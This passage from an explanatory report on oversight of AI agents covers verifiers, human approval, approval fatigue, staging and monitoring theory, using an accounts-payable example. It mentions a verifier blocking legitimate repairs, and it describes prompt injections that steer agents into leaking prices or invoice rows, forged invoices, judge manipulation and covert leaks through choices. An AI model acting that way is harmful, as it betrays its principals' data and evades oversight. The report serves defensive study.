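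The verifier has to treat a fact as established only if a tool result confirms it, whatever the customer or the agent has claimed. The customer's messages establish only choices and consent, so a customer can choose a refund but can't qualify for one by claiming that the airline cancelled the flight.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on simulated customer service tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. With PolicyGuide, the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 46% to 62% for an airline and from 19% to 61% for a telecoms company, whose procedures have many steps in a fixed order. For a retailer, it rose only from 60% to 61%, which could easily be due to chance.

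Another test used simulated customers who invented facts to obtain forbidden changes to airline bookings. These attacks succeeded in 20.0% of trials without a guard, 12.5% with an earlier model judge that checked only the final action, and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. With 20 tasks and four trials of each, that is 16 successful attacks in 80 trials without a guard and 7 with PolicyGuide. A reduction is plausible given the rule about evidence, but the sample is small.

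The telecoms tests provide the closest thing to a count of false alarms. In 10 of 160 runs, the task failed after the verifier told the agent to hand the customer to a human, although the policy offered a repair. Kang and colleagues caution that this is not an error rate for the verifier, but it shows that a model judge can stop legitimate work even when it has been given the whole procedure. The verifier also missed errors. In 52 of the 142 runs that ended with the right result, the agent broke at least one required step or did the steps in the wrong order.

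As tested, PolicyGuide would not be enough to protect a bank account, because its verifier is only advisory. The software blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, sends the agent a correction, and then stops blocking until the customer writes again. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat a blocked change ten times at each of 13 points, every repeat went through. A retry also went through if the verifier crashed. For payments, the software would have to keep blocking a refused change and stop the payment if the verifier crashed.

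The verifier costs about $0.40 per conversation and makes conversations take more than five times as long. At a similar price per invoice, the accounts-payable office would pay about $8 a day, which is worthwhile if the judge prevents even an occasional fraud. The delay would matter little for an invoice but could be a serious problem when a customer is waiting for a reply.

### Text that persuades both models

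The text a judge reads can influence it, just as it can influence the agent. PolicyGuide's verifier reads the whole conversation, including the manipulative customer's messages, and Tang and colleagues' verifier reads the record of the run. If text in an invoice leads the agent to include other suppliers' prices "for reconciliation", it might also lead the judge to accept that reason. If the agent and the judge are the same model, the attacker may need to find only one argument that works. Kang and colleagues say that separate tests are needed for attackers who adapt to the system.

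The company could show the judge only the outgoing email and a short, human-written statement of the task. The planted instruction in the invoice would then not reach the judge directly, though the agent could still copy persuasive text into the email. The judge would also lose context it sometimes needs. For example, a notice that names a second supplier might be a leak, or it might correctly refer to a company that has just taken over the first.

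Fixed rules and model judges work better together if the judge can only refuse requests. The payment system would first apply the purchase-order match, and the judge would then check the requests that passed for problems. A deceived judge could let through a payment that the match had allowed, but it couldn't approve one that the match had refused.

### What has to come from outside the agent

A declared intent adds little protection when the model supplies it. The agent's own account of an action has the same weakness, so a verifier of either kind needs to get several things elsewhere:

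- the identity of the agent, from its credential and not from a field in the request
- the exact values that will be used, as when Agenra retrieves them from its own store
- the user's approval, from the user; Wang and colleagues' system creates a grant only from an authenticated user response
- the facts about the order, delivery and earlier payments, from records that the agent can't edit
- the state of those records at the moment of payment

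A tool result isn't always independent evidence. PolicyGuide's rule works in the airline tests because the tools read the airline's own database. In the accounts-payable office, the tool that reads the inbox returns whatever an outsider has written, so a forged invoice would arrive as a tool result. The company therefore has to specify which fields the verifier may rely on, as with the provenance check in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap. Agenra requires this for addresses and accepts them only from a named field in a designated lookup.

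The records also have to stay independent of the agent as its job grows. A company might ask its accounts-payable agent to enter delivery notes and new orders as well. The payment system would still match every invoice against an order and a delivery note, but an attacker who controlled the agent could now create all three.

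## Human confirmation of specific actions

Even records that the agent can't edit leave out things that people in the office know. A manager may remember that a supplier agreed by phone to cancel a bill, or that the company never wanted to pay for a botched repair. Advocates of confirmation want someone with that knowledge to approve or refuse a specific action before it runs.

Supporters of human confirmation make two main arguments. First, a gate has to infer what the company wanted from a policy, a declaration or a request, while the manager can compare the payment with what she meant. Second, the manager can answer for the result, so if a supplier or an auditor asks why a payment went out, the company can name the person who approved it. The software described in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) supports this by recording each request, the decision, who or what made it,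 and the outcome under one identifier. Confirmation is already common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent runs.

The argument from knowledge depends on asking someone who knows what the company wanted. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A hired reviewer can often tell that an action looks dangerous, but is less likely to know whether the company wanted it.

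### What an approval establishes

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. The second condition has a precedent in European payment rules, which link the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

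Several familiar kinds of approval fail at least one condition:

| Kind of approval | Weakness |
|---|---|
| A "yes" in the agent's own chat | The agent writes the question, and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it |
| A tap on a phone, below text the agent wrote | The person approves a description, which may not match the payment |
| A one-time code | The code doesn't specify which payment it approves |
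| Approval of a whole session or tool | It also covers later actions that the person hasn't seen |

Without a link to the exact action, the action that runs can differ from the one the person approved.

Kodathala and colleagues' design creates this link with software on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The software converts the pending tool call into a standard description of its effect, *Δ*, and computes the description's hash, or fingerprint:

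h = SHA-256(Δ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The software writes the approval screen from *Δ* and puts any explanation from the agent in a box labelled as untrusted. If the person approves, their phone signs a message that commits to *h*, and the software runs only the stored action. Each approval expires and can be used only once. Anyone with the phone's public key can later verify the signature, which helps the company show who approved a payment.

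For the $110 payment, the screen would show the amount from the pending call, the supplier's name and account number from the company's records, and what the company ordered, received and has already paid. The phone signs the fingerprint but doesn't display the action it represents, so the person still relies on the software that draws the screen. The agent must also have no access to the phone, because a signing key stored on the agent's own computer would add no independent protection.

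An approval can go out of date, as can the payment system's own checks. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes cancelling the approval if the records later change, for example because the company has blocked the supplier.

These measures establish that a particular person approved a particular action, but not that the action was harmless, since people can approve a harmful action even when the screen describes it accurately.

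### Approving a consequence

The harm may not be visible in the pending action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the leak of suppliers' prices. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has little reason to refuse.

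Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen for such cumulative violations. It shows the user's original restriction verbatim, the exact pending action and a plain-language description of its combined consequence. In the example, the reviewer sees that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that description. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

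They compared the ledger with three other interfaces in a test with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one interface and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
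|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Parameters, user's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, with the same facts organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The third interface cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the first. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organising those facts. Reviewers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 points lower with the ledger, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may have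 prevented many unsafe approvals or had no effect.

It didn't appear to help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface, perhaps because one sentence can't convey a long chain. The two detailed interfaces were also more tiring, scoring 43 and 44 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for the short description.

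Half the requests in the test were unsafe, and even the best interface let through about a quarter of those. Reviewers in an office where fraud is rare would have less reason to be suspicious, and Hossain and colleagues expect approving out of habit to become the main danger there. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%. If the manager refused genuine payments at the ledger's rate, she would stop almost 3 of the 20 each day. The real number would probably be lower, because the test gave volunteers good reason to refuse.

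### Tracking where a file came from

The ledger's statement is only as good as the record behind it. Software that the agent can't alter logs each tool call with its actual parameters and effects. A lineage tracker then works out which earlier material each file came from. If the agent writes a new file *z′* from inputs *z₁* to *zₖ*, the file's lineage *L* follows the rule

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

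The new file's lineage therefore includes every input and everything in those inputs' own lineages. Copying the raw rows into report.csv or renaming the file doesn't remove them from its lineage. In the accounts-payable office, a payment notice that the agent wrote from 39 other suppliers' invoices would have all 39 in its lineage, and the approval screen could show this. The rule is deliberately cautious and assumes a connection even if the agent copied nothing from an input.

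A monitor compares the predicted effect of the pending action with the user's restriction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". Hossain and colleagues tested it without human reviewers at 120 points where the next action would break the restriction. The monitor detected 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

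The monitor also served as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. For an agent running the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the gate reduced the number of attacked runs with an unsafe effect from 52 of 120 (43.3%) to 6 (5.0%). The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with the gate and 104 without it. An agent running Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern. Stronger models might attempt fewer unsafe actions, so the reduction may not be the same size for them.

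The monitor depended heavily on history. The full version detected 86.2% of cumulative violations, compared with 60.0% without the links between files and 20.0% without any record of earlier steps. When the log was missing some events, detection fell to 63.8%, and blocking every unknown let the agent finish only 76.7% of harmless tasks. A company whose tools keep incomplete logs should expect similar problems.

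These results support the gate more strongly than the approval screen. The gate stopped most unsafe effects without human review, while volunteers who saw accurate statements still approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, although the two tests used different cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the gate should handle the cases it can decide and that people should judge the unknown ones, with the missing evidence stated. They also warn that reviewers may trust a confident but mistaken summary. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice an error.

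### Approval fatigue

People approved requests without reading them long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues connect the problem to research on consent and permission dialogs. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to automatically accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions apps requested at installation. A 2013 study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt was more encouraging, because it found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

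Agents can make many more requests for approval than a phone or a browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of testers refused the command, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers refused only six that it had allowed.

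Anthropic was testing its own product to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so those who reached 50 prompts may just have clicked faster. Still, 13.6% is so low that human approval would be a weak safeguard even if people were several times more careful with their own work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

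According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for an agent that spends minutes editing files, but it works less well for an accounts-payable agent, because a payment may go through before anyone can interrupt.

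*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise.

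Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults would naturally approve more and comment less, and the agents were updated during the seven months, so their code may have improved. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't distinguish habituation from justified trust. It also covers finished code, which a team can inspect again later, rather than live actions such as payments.

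Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its actions more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents, since heavier use might explain both the awareness and the approvals.

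The answers are self-reported, and it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk action quickly. But 21% said they often approved the reading of passwords or other sensitive files without close review. The survey also raises doubts about whether the person who approves an action can answer for the result. About half of the developers sometimes approved agent-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried about responsibility for code that they didn't understand or no longer felt was theirs. An auditor would know whom to ask about such an approval, but that person may be unable to explain the decision.

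*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, including cases of damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompts didn't give users enough information to decide, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The reports therefore suggest that more attention from users wouldn't be enough to fix every prompt. They don't show how often prompts prevented damage, because few people report a problem that didn't happen.

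### Staging and undo

The main response to approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to do this. An "always allow" button stops the prompts but also permits later actions the person might have refused. Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect, so the agent can work inside it without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but a sandbox protects the user only if it is configured correctly. A budget can also replace some repeated approvals.

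Staging reduces the number of confirmation prompts. The agent carries out reversible actions in a form that the company can still discard, and a person decides later whether to keep the results. The agent has to ask in advance only about irreversible actions. Metere, whose company Enclawed develops software of this kind, calls an action reversible if the system can restore the previous state by itself. A database change that the system can roll back is therefore reversible, but sending an email is not, because the sender can't make the recipient forget it.

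Zhong and colleagues built a staging system for files, called YoloFS. It works as follows:

1. When the agent changes, deletes or renames a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the original intact. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened.
2. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
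3. If the agent tries to read or change something that the user's rules don't already cover, such as a file holding a secret key, YoloFS pauses and asks the user. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret.
4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes or approve its own requests.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but they remained staged, so a user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and success rates were about the same.

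A script approved every request in these tests, so the results show fewer interruptions but can't show whether people would make better decisions. In the three tasks where the agent detected nothing wrong, the final review was the only protection left, and a tired user might approve that too. Users may take more care at that stage. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts. However, people may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the gap doesn't prove that they look harder for danger. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected a list of code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, perhaps because the list gave them something concrete to check.

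How much staging reduces the number of prompts depends on the agent's work. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking only about those would mean about one prompt per 125 actions. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. The accounts-payable agent sends money and email, so almost everything it does is hard to reverse. Metere warns that asking a person about every irreversible action leads to rubber-stamping. He proposes checking an agent's instruction packages in advance and asking only about actions that the check didn't cover.

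### Counting the prompts in the accounts-payable office

The office can make payments reversible for a few hours by delaying them. The agent prepares payments during the day, and the payment and mail systems hold the payments and their matching notices until 16:00. Until then, anyone in the office can cancel a payment at no cost, and only its release to the bank is irreversible. A few hours' delay rarely matters for an invoice.

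The office then has to decide which payments a person should check individually. Suppose that 18 of the day's 20 invoices average $80 and the other two average $380, which gives the usual total of $2,200. If the only invoices above $250 are those two, the choice of rule has a large effect on the number of prompts:

| What a person has to approve | Prompts per day | Prompts in 22 working days |
|---|---|---|
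| Every payment and every notice | 40 | 880 |
| Every payment, with notices from a fixed template | 20 | 440 |
| Each payment above $250, and the day's batch as a whole | 3 | 66 |
| Each payment above $250 only | 2 | 44 |

At the ledger's median of 33 seconds per decision, 20 approvals would take only 11 minutes a day, but the company would be relying on someone to stay alert through 440 nearly identical requests a month. *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates fatigue with a reviewer's three-hundredth routine approval. The manager would reach that number in 15 working days at 20 approvals a day, and in 150 at two a day.

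The threshold leaves 18 payments a day without an individual check. An attacker who controlled the agent could keep each payment at $250 or less, and the $2,500 daily budget would allow ten payments of $250. The purchase-order match should stop most of these payments. The threshold should also apply to each supplier's total for the day, so that splitting a bill doesn't avoid the prompt.

Any payment to a newly changed account number should also need approval, whatever the amount. If each of the 40 suppliers changes banks once every five years, this adds about eight approval requests a year. A forged letter can fool the manager too, so she should call the supplier on a number the company already had, to get evidence that came from neither the agent nor the letter's author.

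The manager could start approving the daily batch out of habit. The payment system can make the review easier by listing unusual payments first, such as a bill much larger than that supplier's last one. The company also needs to check whether the manager is still reading the list. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject requests, and planting incorrect requests that the system will block even if the reviewer approves them. If 1 invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, the office would receive a fraudulent invoice only about every 50 working days, so planting an incorrect one each week would reveal a lapse much sooner.

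## Whether rules about actions can stand in for rules about consequences

Parameter limits, budgets, purchase-order matches and manager approvals determine whether an action may go ahead. The company cares about the consequences, such as whether it lost money or whether a supplier learned what its rivals charge. Advocates of action rules believe that enough well-drawn rules come close to a rule against harm, because each one blocks another way of causing it. Critics reply that harm often comes from a combination of actions, or from an effect that isn't visible in any single call, so a company could keep adding rules and still not have the equivalent of a rule against harm.

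Part of this dispute has a mathematical answer. Computer scientists worked out long ago which policies software can enforce by watching a program run, and in 2026 researchers applied those results to AI agents.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

An agent's trace is the full sequence of actions it takes in one run. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined what software can enforce by monitoring a run step by step and stopping it just before a violation. Firewalls and gates on tool calls both work this way.

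Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some specified bad thing never happens. These rules meet three conditions:

- whether a run complies depends on that run alone, and not on what happens in other runs
- once a run has broken the rule, nothing later in the run can repair it
- every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps

"Never pay for the same order twice" is a safety property, but "pay every supplier eventually" isn't, because the company could always pay later and a monitor could therefore never detect a violation. Adding a 30-day deadline makes the second rule a safety property too.

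Safety properties can cover combinations of actions. Schneider's example is a rule that lets a program read files and send messages, but not send a message after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state, moves to a second state when the program reads a file, and from then on rejects every message. A monitor can track a budget, a payment history or the source of each file in the same way, though it has to store more information. So the critics are wrong if they mean that action rules can never catch a harmful combination.

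Several of Schneider's monitors can also be applied to the same run and together enforce all their rules, so a company can split a complicated policy into simple ones. This is good theoretical support for combining many action rules, but it doesn't establish that the combined rules match what the company intended. In the accounts-payable office, the rule against sending after reading would prevent the leak of suppliers' prices, but it would also block every payment notice, because the agent has to read an invoice before it can write the notice. Schneider warns that a stricter substitute for the intended policy can forbid harmless runs and, in the extreme case, all runs.

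Most gates for agents refuse a single call and let the run continue. Basin et al. (2012) describe research by Ligatti and others on more powerful monitors of this sort, which can suppress or insert actions as well as stop a run. But some policies depend on information about other runs, which even these monitors lack.

### Policies that concern several runs

In an example from *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a monitor can check each run separately to see whether its mean response time is below one second. It can't check the mean response time over all runs this way, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

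An ordinary rule about runs allows or forbids each run on its own. Clarkson and Schneider describe a more general kind of policy, which they call a hyperproperty, that accepts or rejects the whole set of runs a system can produce. Every policy they examined on the flow of secret information needed this form, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the system would have sent in another run, where the secret was different.

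Restricting a system further can also make it violate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that arbitrarily outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Restricting it to always output the secret bit adds no new behavior, but the program then reveals the secret every time. Rules that are broken only by pairs of runs don't have this problem, because removing runs never creates a new offending pair. The rule in the next example is of this kind, but a monitor of a single run still can't enforce it exactly.

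### The calendar assistant

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that has to find a time for a team meeting. The user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy. The assistant can read the reasons in the calendar.

Suppose one busy slot in the user's calendar holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers the team slot 10. In a second run, the same slots are free, but the busy one holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are truthful, and the user permits both. But a colleague who knows the assistant's habits can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11.

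The rule that the assistant breaks applies to every pair of runs *t* and *t′*:

if q(t) = q(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then α(t) = α(t′)

Here *q* is the request and any other non-secret input, *D* is the view of the calendar the user has authorised, and *α* is the part of the disclosure that matters to the policy, such as which slots the assistant offers and to whom. In words, if two runs have the same request and the same free and busy slots, the assistant must disclose the same thing in both.

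Software that tracks confidential data through a run usually misses this leak, because the assistant copies nothing from the reason into its message. The reason affects only which slot the assistant picks. A stricter tracker could treat every choice the assistant makes after reading the reasons as contaminated, but it would then reject nearly every offer.

The accounts-payable agent could leak information in the same way. Suppose the company lets it pay bills on either Thursday or Friday, and the inbox contains quotations from rival suppliers. If the agent pays a supplier on Friday whenever a rival has quoted a lower price, a supplier that spots the pattern learns that a rival has undercut it, even though every payment is permitted and no notice mentions the quotation.

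### The theorem and its proof

Pandey and colleagues prove that if a monitor sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm about this rule, it detects no violations of the rule at all. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any single run. The rule can compare it only with itself, and a run always has the same request, authorised view and disclosure as itself. The run therefore complies.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can't object to a run that complies.
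3. Since every single run complies, the monitor can't object to any run.
4. A violation consists of two runs, and the monitor accepts both. It therefore detects no violations.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides, so replacing a fixed rule with a better language model or a human expert makes no difference.

This argument depends largely on how a violation is defined, and a sceptic might object that an alarm about a message hardly seems false if the assistant really does leak. A further theorem in the paper answers this objection. For any message, Pandey and colleagues construct two assistants that could have sent it, one whose choice of slot does not depend on the reason and one whose choice does. A monitor that sees only the message has to give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them.

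This version also suits language models better because their output varies by chance. Under the simple rule, an assistant that picked randomly between two free slots would count as leaking, although its choice reveals nothing. Pandey and colleagues therefore ask whether the probability of each offer depends on the reason. Comparing runs then gives only statistical evidence, and no finite number of runs can settle the question for every possible assistant.

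### What the theorem leaves open

Many violations can be detected from a single run. Pandey and colleagues divide a user's authorisation into five parts: the task, the purpose of a disclosure, the source of data, consent and delegation. A single-run monitor with enough information can enforce most of these, but checking purpose can require comparing runs. The four abuses of the accounts-payable agent all show up in one run or in the company's payment history. The theorem therefore doesn't weaken the purchase-order match, or the monitor that traced raw invoice rows into a file meant for an auditor.

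If false alarms are acceptable, a monitor could block every offer once the assistant has read the reasons for busy slots, but this would stop most of the assistant's useful work along with the leak. The other ways to detect the violation are to audit the assistant on test calendars that differ only in the hidden reasons, or to compare runs while the assistant is in use. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys existing methods for monitoring several runs together.

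Preventing the leak is easier than detecting it. If the software that picks the slot receives only the free and busy times, the user's reasons for being busy can't influence the choice. But the user loses any benefit of using them. For example, an assistant that didn't know about an interview might book a meeting straight after it.

Advocates of action rules can also reply that, under the paper's own conditions, the theorem matters only if the rules on single runs leave the assistant some choice. If a rule requires it to offer the earliest free slot, the authorised view determines the offer, and an ordinary monitor can check it. Similarly, a rule to pay all suppliers on Thursday would stop the accounts-payable agent from signalling through the payment date. The rule would also forbid many harmless Friday payments, but the company may not mind. An agent that negotiates prices or writes free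 text needs much more discretion, and removing that discretion would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

Pandey and colleagues also built a tool, AL-SYNTH, that searches for the shortest run, or pair of runs, that passes every individual check but breaks the overall policy. To find a pair, it simulates two copies of the system side by side. On one small model, it found the shortest violation in under a tenth of a second, even when the run had twelve steps. It could help a company find gaps between its rules before an attacker does. But the company would first have to describe its tools and overall policy formally, including what each purpose authorises, and much of that requires human judgement.

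### Tests of judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues tested the theorem in practice by asking nine language models to judge the calendar assistant's actions. Each model saw ten versions of the scenario three times. When they judged one action at a time, eight of the nine, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never blocked the leaking assistant. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it in 3 of 30 trials, but also blocked a harmless assistant in 1 of 30. All nine always blocked an obvious attack in which the assistant forwarded material to an outsider.

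The same models then saw both runs together. Eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The contrast illustrates the theorem well, but it isn't evidence of careless judging, because a single run contained no sign of the leak. These counts cover only pairs that leaked, so they don't measure how often a model would object to a harmless pair.

A separate experiment tested cumulative violations, which a single run can reveal and the theorem doesn't cover. Qwen3-30B, acting as a calendar agent, could make several disclosures that were each acceptable but together exceeded what the user had agreed to.

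| Guard | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up disclosures and blocks any that exceed the user's consent | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The guard that added up disclosures stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs in two control conditions. That result supports the case for action rules, although the guard's designers knew which total to count. The model also mattered, since an agent running Gemma-4 committed no violations in 60 runs without a guard.

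Claude Sonnet 4.6 also committed none of the violations that Pandey and colleagues tested for. It refused to forward material to an outsider in 10 trials and stayed within a narrow permission to share in another 10. In 80 trials of the scheduling task, its offers didn't depend on the hidden reason. But these samples are small, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% on each task with 10 trials and 3.7% on the scheduling task.

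In the scheduling test, the researchers read the messages and found that the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. A statistical analysis had initially suggested a leak because it found a consistent difference between the conditions, but that difference was a word that happened to appear more often in one of them. When runs are compared, someone therefore still has to judge which differences matter.

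Pandey and colleagues also examined the designs of six existing safeguards, without running them, to see which of eight classes of violation each could cover. Approval of individual tool calls covered none. CaMeL, which tracks data and restricts capabilities, covered five, and Fides and SAFEFLOW, which label confidential and untrusted data, each covered seven. None of the six compared runs, so none covered the calendar leak. The zero for approvals understates what people catch, since they do refuse some unsafe requests, but it is accurate as a measure of whether approval catches a class reliably.

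### Limiting consequences directly

The alternative is to write the rule about outcomes and let software work out which actions satisfy it. The software must predict an action's outcome, choose a baseline to compare it with, and value the difference. A monitor in Schneider's sense does none of this, because it decides from the steps it has observed so far.

Each part is difficult even for a $110 payment. If the baseline is yesterday's bank balance, every payment counts as a loss. If the baseline is what would happen without the payment, paying a genuine bill might avoid a late fee, while paying a forged one brings no benefit. The software then has to determine whether the bill is genuine, and the purchase-order match depends on the same fact.

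Researchers studied these choices in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The penalty's weight, β, should be large enough to stop an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but small enough to let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

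Krakovna and colleagues found that reasonable-looking baselines can encourage strange behaviour:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The state of the world at the start | The agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it, because eating it is irreversible |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts it back to break, as it would have done without the agent |
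| The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent puts a vase on the belt without penalty, because the vase breaks several steps later |

They prefer the last baseline and correct its flaw by simulating what happens next with and without the action. The correction works only if the simulation is accurate.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues measure the deviation by how many options the agent has lost. Let R(s; x) be a score for how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*, with 1 if it is already there and 0 if it can't get there at all. Relative reachability compares the current state *s* with the baseline *s′* over all possible states:

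deviation = the average over x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so it brings a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

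penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty covers gains as well as losses, so that an agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off to keep its options open.

The goals don't have to describe what the designers value. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random, and five of these were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small grid-based worlds. Their explanation is that very different goals depend on many of the same conditions, so an action that spoils one tends to spoil others. This result is attractive to anyone who doubts that people can list every harm in advance.

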